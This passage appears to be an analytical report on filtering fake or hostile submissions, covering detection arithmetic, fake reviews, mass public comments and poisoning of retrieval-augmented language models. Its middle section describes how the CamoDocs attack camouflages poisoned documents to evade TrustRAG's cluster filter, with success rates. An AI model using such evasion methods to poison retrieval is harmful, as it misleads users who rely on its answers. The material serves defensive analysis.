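Suppose a filter catches a share d of the hostile items and wrongly removes a share f of the honest ones. The hostile share of what remains is

ε(1 − d) / [ε(1 − d) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)]

The first two rows of the table start from 76%, the hostile share that the UK government reported in its vaping consultation.

| Hostile share before | Hostile items caught | Honest items removed | Hostile share after | Honest share of removed items |
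|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 95% | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 76% | 70% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 72% |

In a badly flooded pool, a filter that catches 70% of hostile items still leaves as many hostile items as honest ones, and no counting rule can then recover the honest view. In an almost clean pool, a stronger filter removes far more honest items than hostile ones. An operator should therefore estimate the hostile share before setting the filter's strictness.

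The attacker can also respond by sending more hostile items. If the detection rate stays the same, multiplying their number by (1 − f)/(1 − d) restores the original hostile share. That means sending 19 times as many against the 95% filter and about three times as many against the 70% one. At UK prices, the stronger filter would raise the cost of the earlier attack from $590 to about $11,000.

### Judging reviews one at a time

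A filter that examines only the text of each review may fall far short of 95%. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to distinguish real product reviews from ones written by a language model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did equally badly or worse. People tended to doubt positive reviews and were easily fooled by fake negative ones, while the models tended to classify reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

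Suppose a filter has the same 50.8% accuracy on an even mix of real and fake reviews and flags half of them. In a pool where 20% of the reviews are fake, it would remove about half of the real reviews but lower the fake share only to 19.5%.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Meng and colleagues also cite a study in which a model trained specifically to detect fake reviews did well, though other research suggests that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show which text is hostile, since honest people use AI too.

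Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy checks that the reviewer bought the product. With such a check, a competitor would have to spend about $176,000 to post 5,873 reviews of a $30 kettle. The maker could buy its own kettles and get most of the money back. If the marketplace kept 15% of each sale, the same number of reviews would cost the maker about $26,000 in commission, plus shipping. The check also excludes honest reviewers who received the kettle as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

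### The trade-off between volume and concealment

A single fake review may look ordinary, but a thousand of them may share phrases, timing or addresses. Removing exact duplicates catches the crudest attacks. To catch paraphrases, software can convert each text into an embedding and look for clusters of texts with similar meanings.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against TrustRAG, a defence that removes unusually tight clusters of documents and documents that conflict with what the model already knows. To avoid forming such clusters, the researchers mixed false claims with harmless text and replaced some words to make the documents less alike. They added 10 to 25 hostile documents for each question to a collection of 5.2 million, and Llama 3.1 8B read up to five of the best matches.

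| Hostile documents added per question | Hostile share of search results | Hostile share after the filter | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 70% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 93% | 71% | 26.8% |
| 20 | 93% | 66% | 24.0% |
| 25 | 95% | 48% | 19.0% |

Ten hostile documents filled nearly all five places, so adding more gave the attacker little extra exposure. Jung and colleagues suggest that the additional documents formed a denser cluster, which the filter could recognise more easily. That fits the sharp drop in the hostile share after filtering at 25 documents. But the researchers created the extra documents by cutting the same drafts into smaller pieces, so the documents also became shorter. Their shorter length may explain why the success rate fell between 10 and 20 documents even though the hostile share after filtering was similar.

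CorruptRAG, another attack, gives cleaner evidence. It uses a short, fixed template, and a single document built this way succeeded against TrustRAG 30.0% of the time. Ten together succeeded 8.3% of the time.

Jung and colleagues also prove that documents near the question can't be very far from each other. For any set of hostile documents,

average squared distance to the question = spread of the documents + squared distance from their centre to the question

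The spread of the attacker's documents is their average squared distance from their own centre. It can never exceed their average squared distance from the question, so an attacker who puts every document close to the question, where the search will find it, also puts the documents close together. Spreading them out makes them harder to detect but less likely to appear in the search results.

In the experiments, the attack could lose effectiveness whether attackers included the question in their documents or left it out. When the camouflaged documents contained the question word for word, a simple check for that text cut the attack's success rate to 7.8%, compared with 75.2% without the question. On another question set, MS MARCO, leaving the question out lowered the average success rate across seven defences from 47% to 25%.

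Cluster filters can also greatly reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On a set of questions about invented news events, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, all of them honest. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, barely above the 3.3% that the model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA, where the model already knew many of the answers, the filter removed 13% of the documents and accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. An operator who tested the filter only on facts the model already knew would miss most of the harm.

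Every additional hostile item helps the attacker in a vote, unlike in a search that returns only five results. But hiding thousands of items from a cluster filter takes different wording, separate accounts and addresses, and staggered timing, all of which raise the attacker's costs. Cluster filters, like fees, therefore protect close results least, because an attacker who needs only 204 items to overturn a result can hide them much more easily than one who needs 5,900.

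### Campaigns by real people

A cluster of identical texts may come from one hostile party or from a thousand people who support the same campaign. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) treats mass campaigns, automated comments and comments under false names as distinct problems. A person who sends a form letter can sincerely support it, but a letter sent in a stolen name isn't evidence of what the named person thinks.

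It can be hard to tell whether a flood of comments comes from the people named as senders. An air-quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing its proposed standards through CiviClick, a platform for organising campaigns. GovTech reports that CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted over half a million people. A 4% response rate would produce 20,000 messages, so the volume alone doesn't prove fraud. But when the regulator contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it, according to *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026), a statement by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wants an investigation. The chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, Canary Media reports. The regulator told Planning Magazine that it was looking for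 ways to protect the integrity of comments while encouraging everyone to take part.

We can't estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false from three denials unless we also know how many people replied. A larger random sample could give a useful estimate. If 100 senders replied and 30 denied sending the message, the false share would probably be between 22% and 40%. However, people who ignore the agency's email may differ from those who reply.

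The agency still has to decide how to count the genuine letters. Suppose it receives 1,000 individually written responses, 450 in favour of a proposal and 550 against, and 800 copies of a form letter in favour. It contacts a random sample of the form letter's named senders, and three-quarters confirm that they sent it.

| Treatment of the form letter | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
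| Count every copy | 1,250 | 550 | 69% |
| Count three-quarters of the copies | 1,050 | 550 | 66% |
| Count the letter once | 451 | 550 | 45% |
| Discard the letter | 450 | 550 | 45% |

Discarding the letter leaves out about 600 real people and reverses the result. Counting every genuine copy favours the better-organised side, because its opponents may have just as many supporters but no mailing list.

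How much weight to give similar submissions depends partly on what the agency wants to know. If the 3,682 submissions about the Sydney go-kart track had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, their effective sample size would be about ten. Counting them as ten might be reasonable if the council wanted to know whether the track causes traffic jams, since most of them probably repeat the same evidence. But if the council wants to know how many people support the track, it should count every real supporter.

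An agent can separate the two questions by reporting each cluster with its size. It would read one copy of the form letter, then report how many people appear to have sent it (800), how many probably did (about 600), and how many added text of their own. This avoids repetition bias and lets officials decide how much weight the number deserves. The software should keep those additions, because one may contain a fact that nobody else mentioned.

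Scully and Henderson oppose friction and want legislators to use tools that look for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. They argue that an attacker would have to invent many different people who agree on nothing except the attacker's point, and that checks on where submissions come from would catch this. But a language model can easily write such varied submissions, so the defence still depends heavily on identity checks. If the tool ignored the size of each opinion group, it might also give a view held by most of the public less weight than it deserves.

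An agency can also ask the public directly what it thinks. The Brennan Center recommends regular surveys of known constituents and more opportunities to take part in person. Attackers would find it much harder to get into a random sample chosen by the agency than to flood an open comment form. However, a survey takes time and money, and is less likely than an open form to reach an engineer who knows why a proposed standard won't work.
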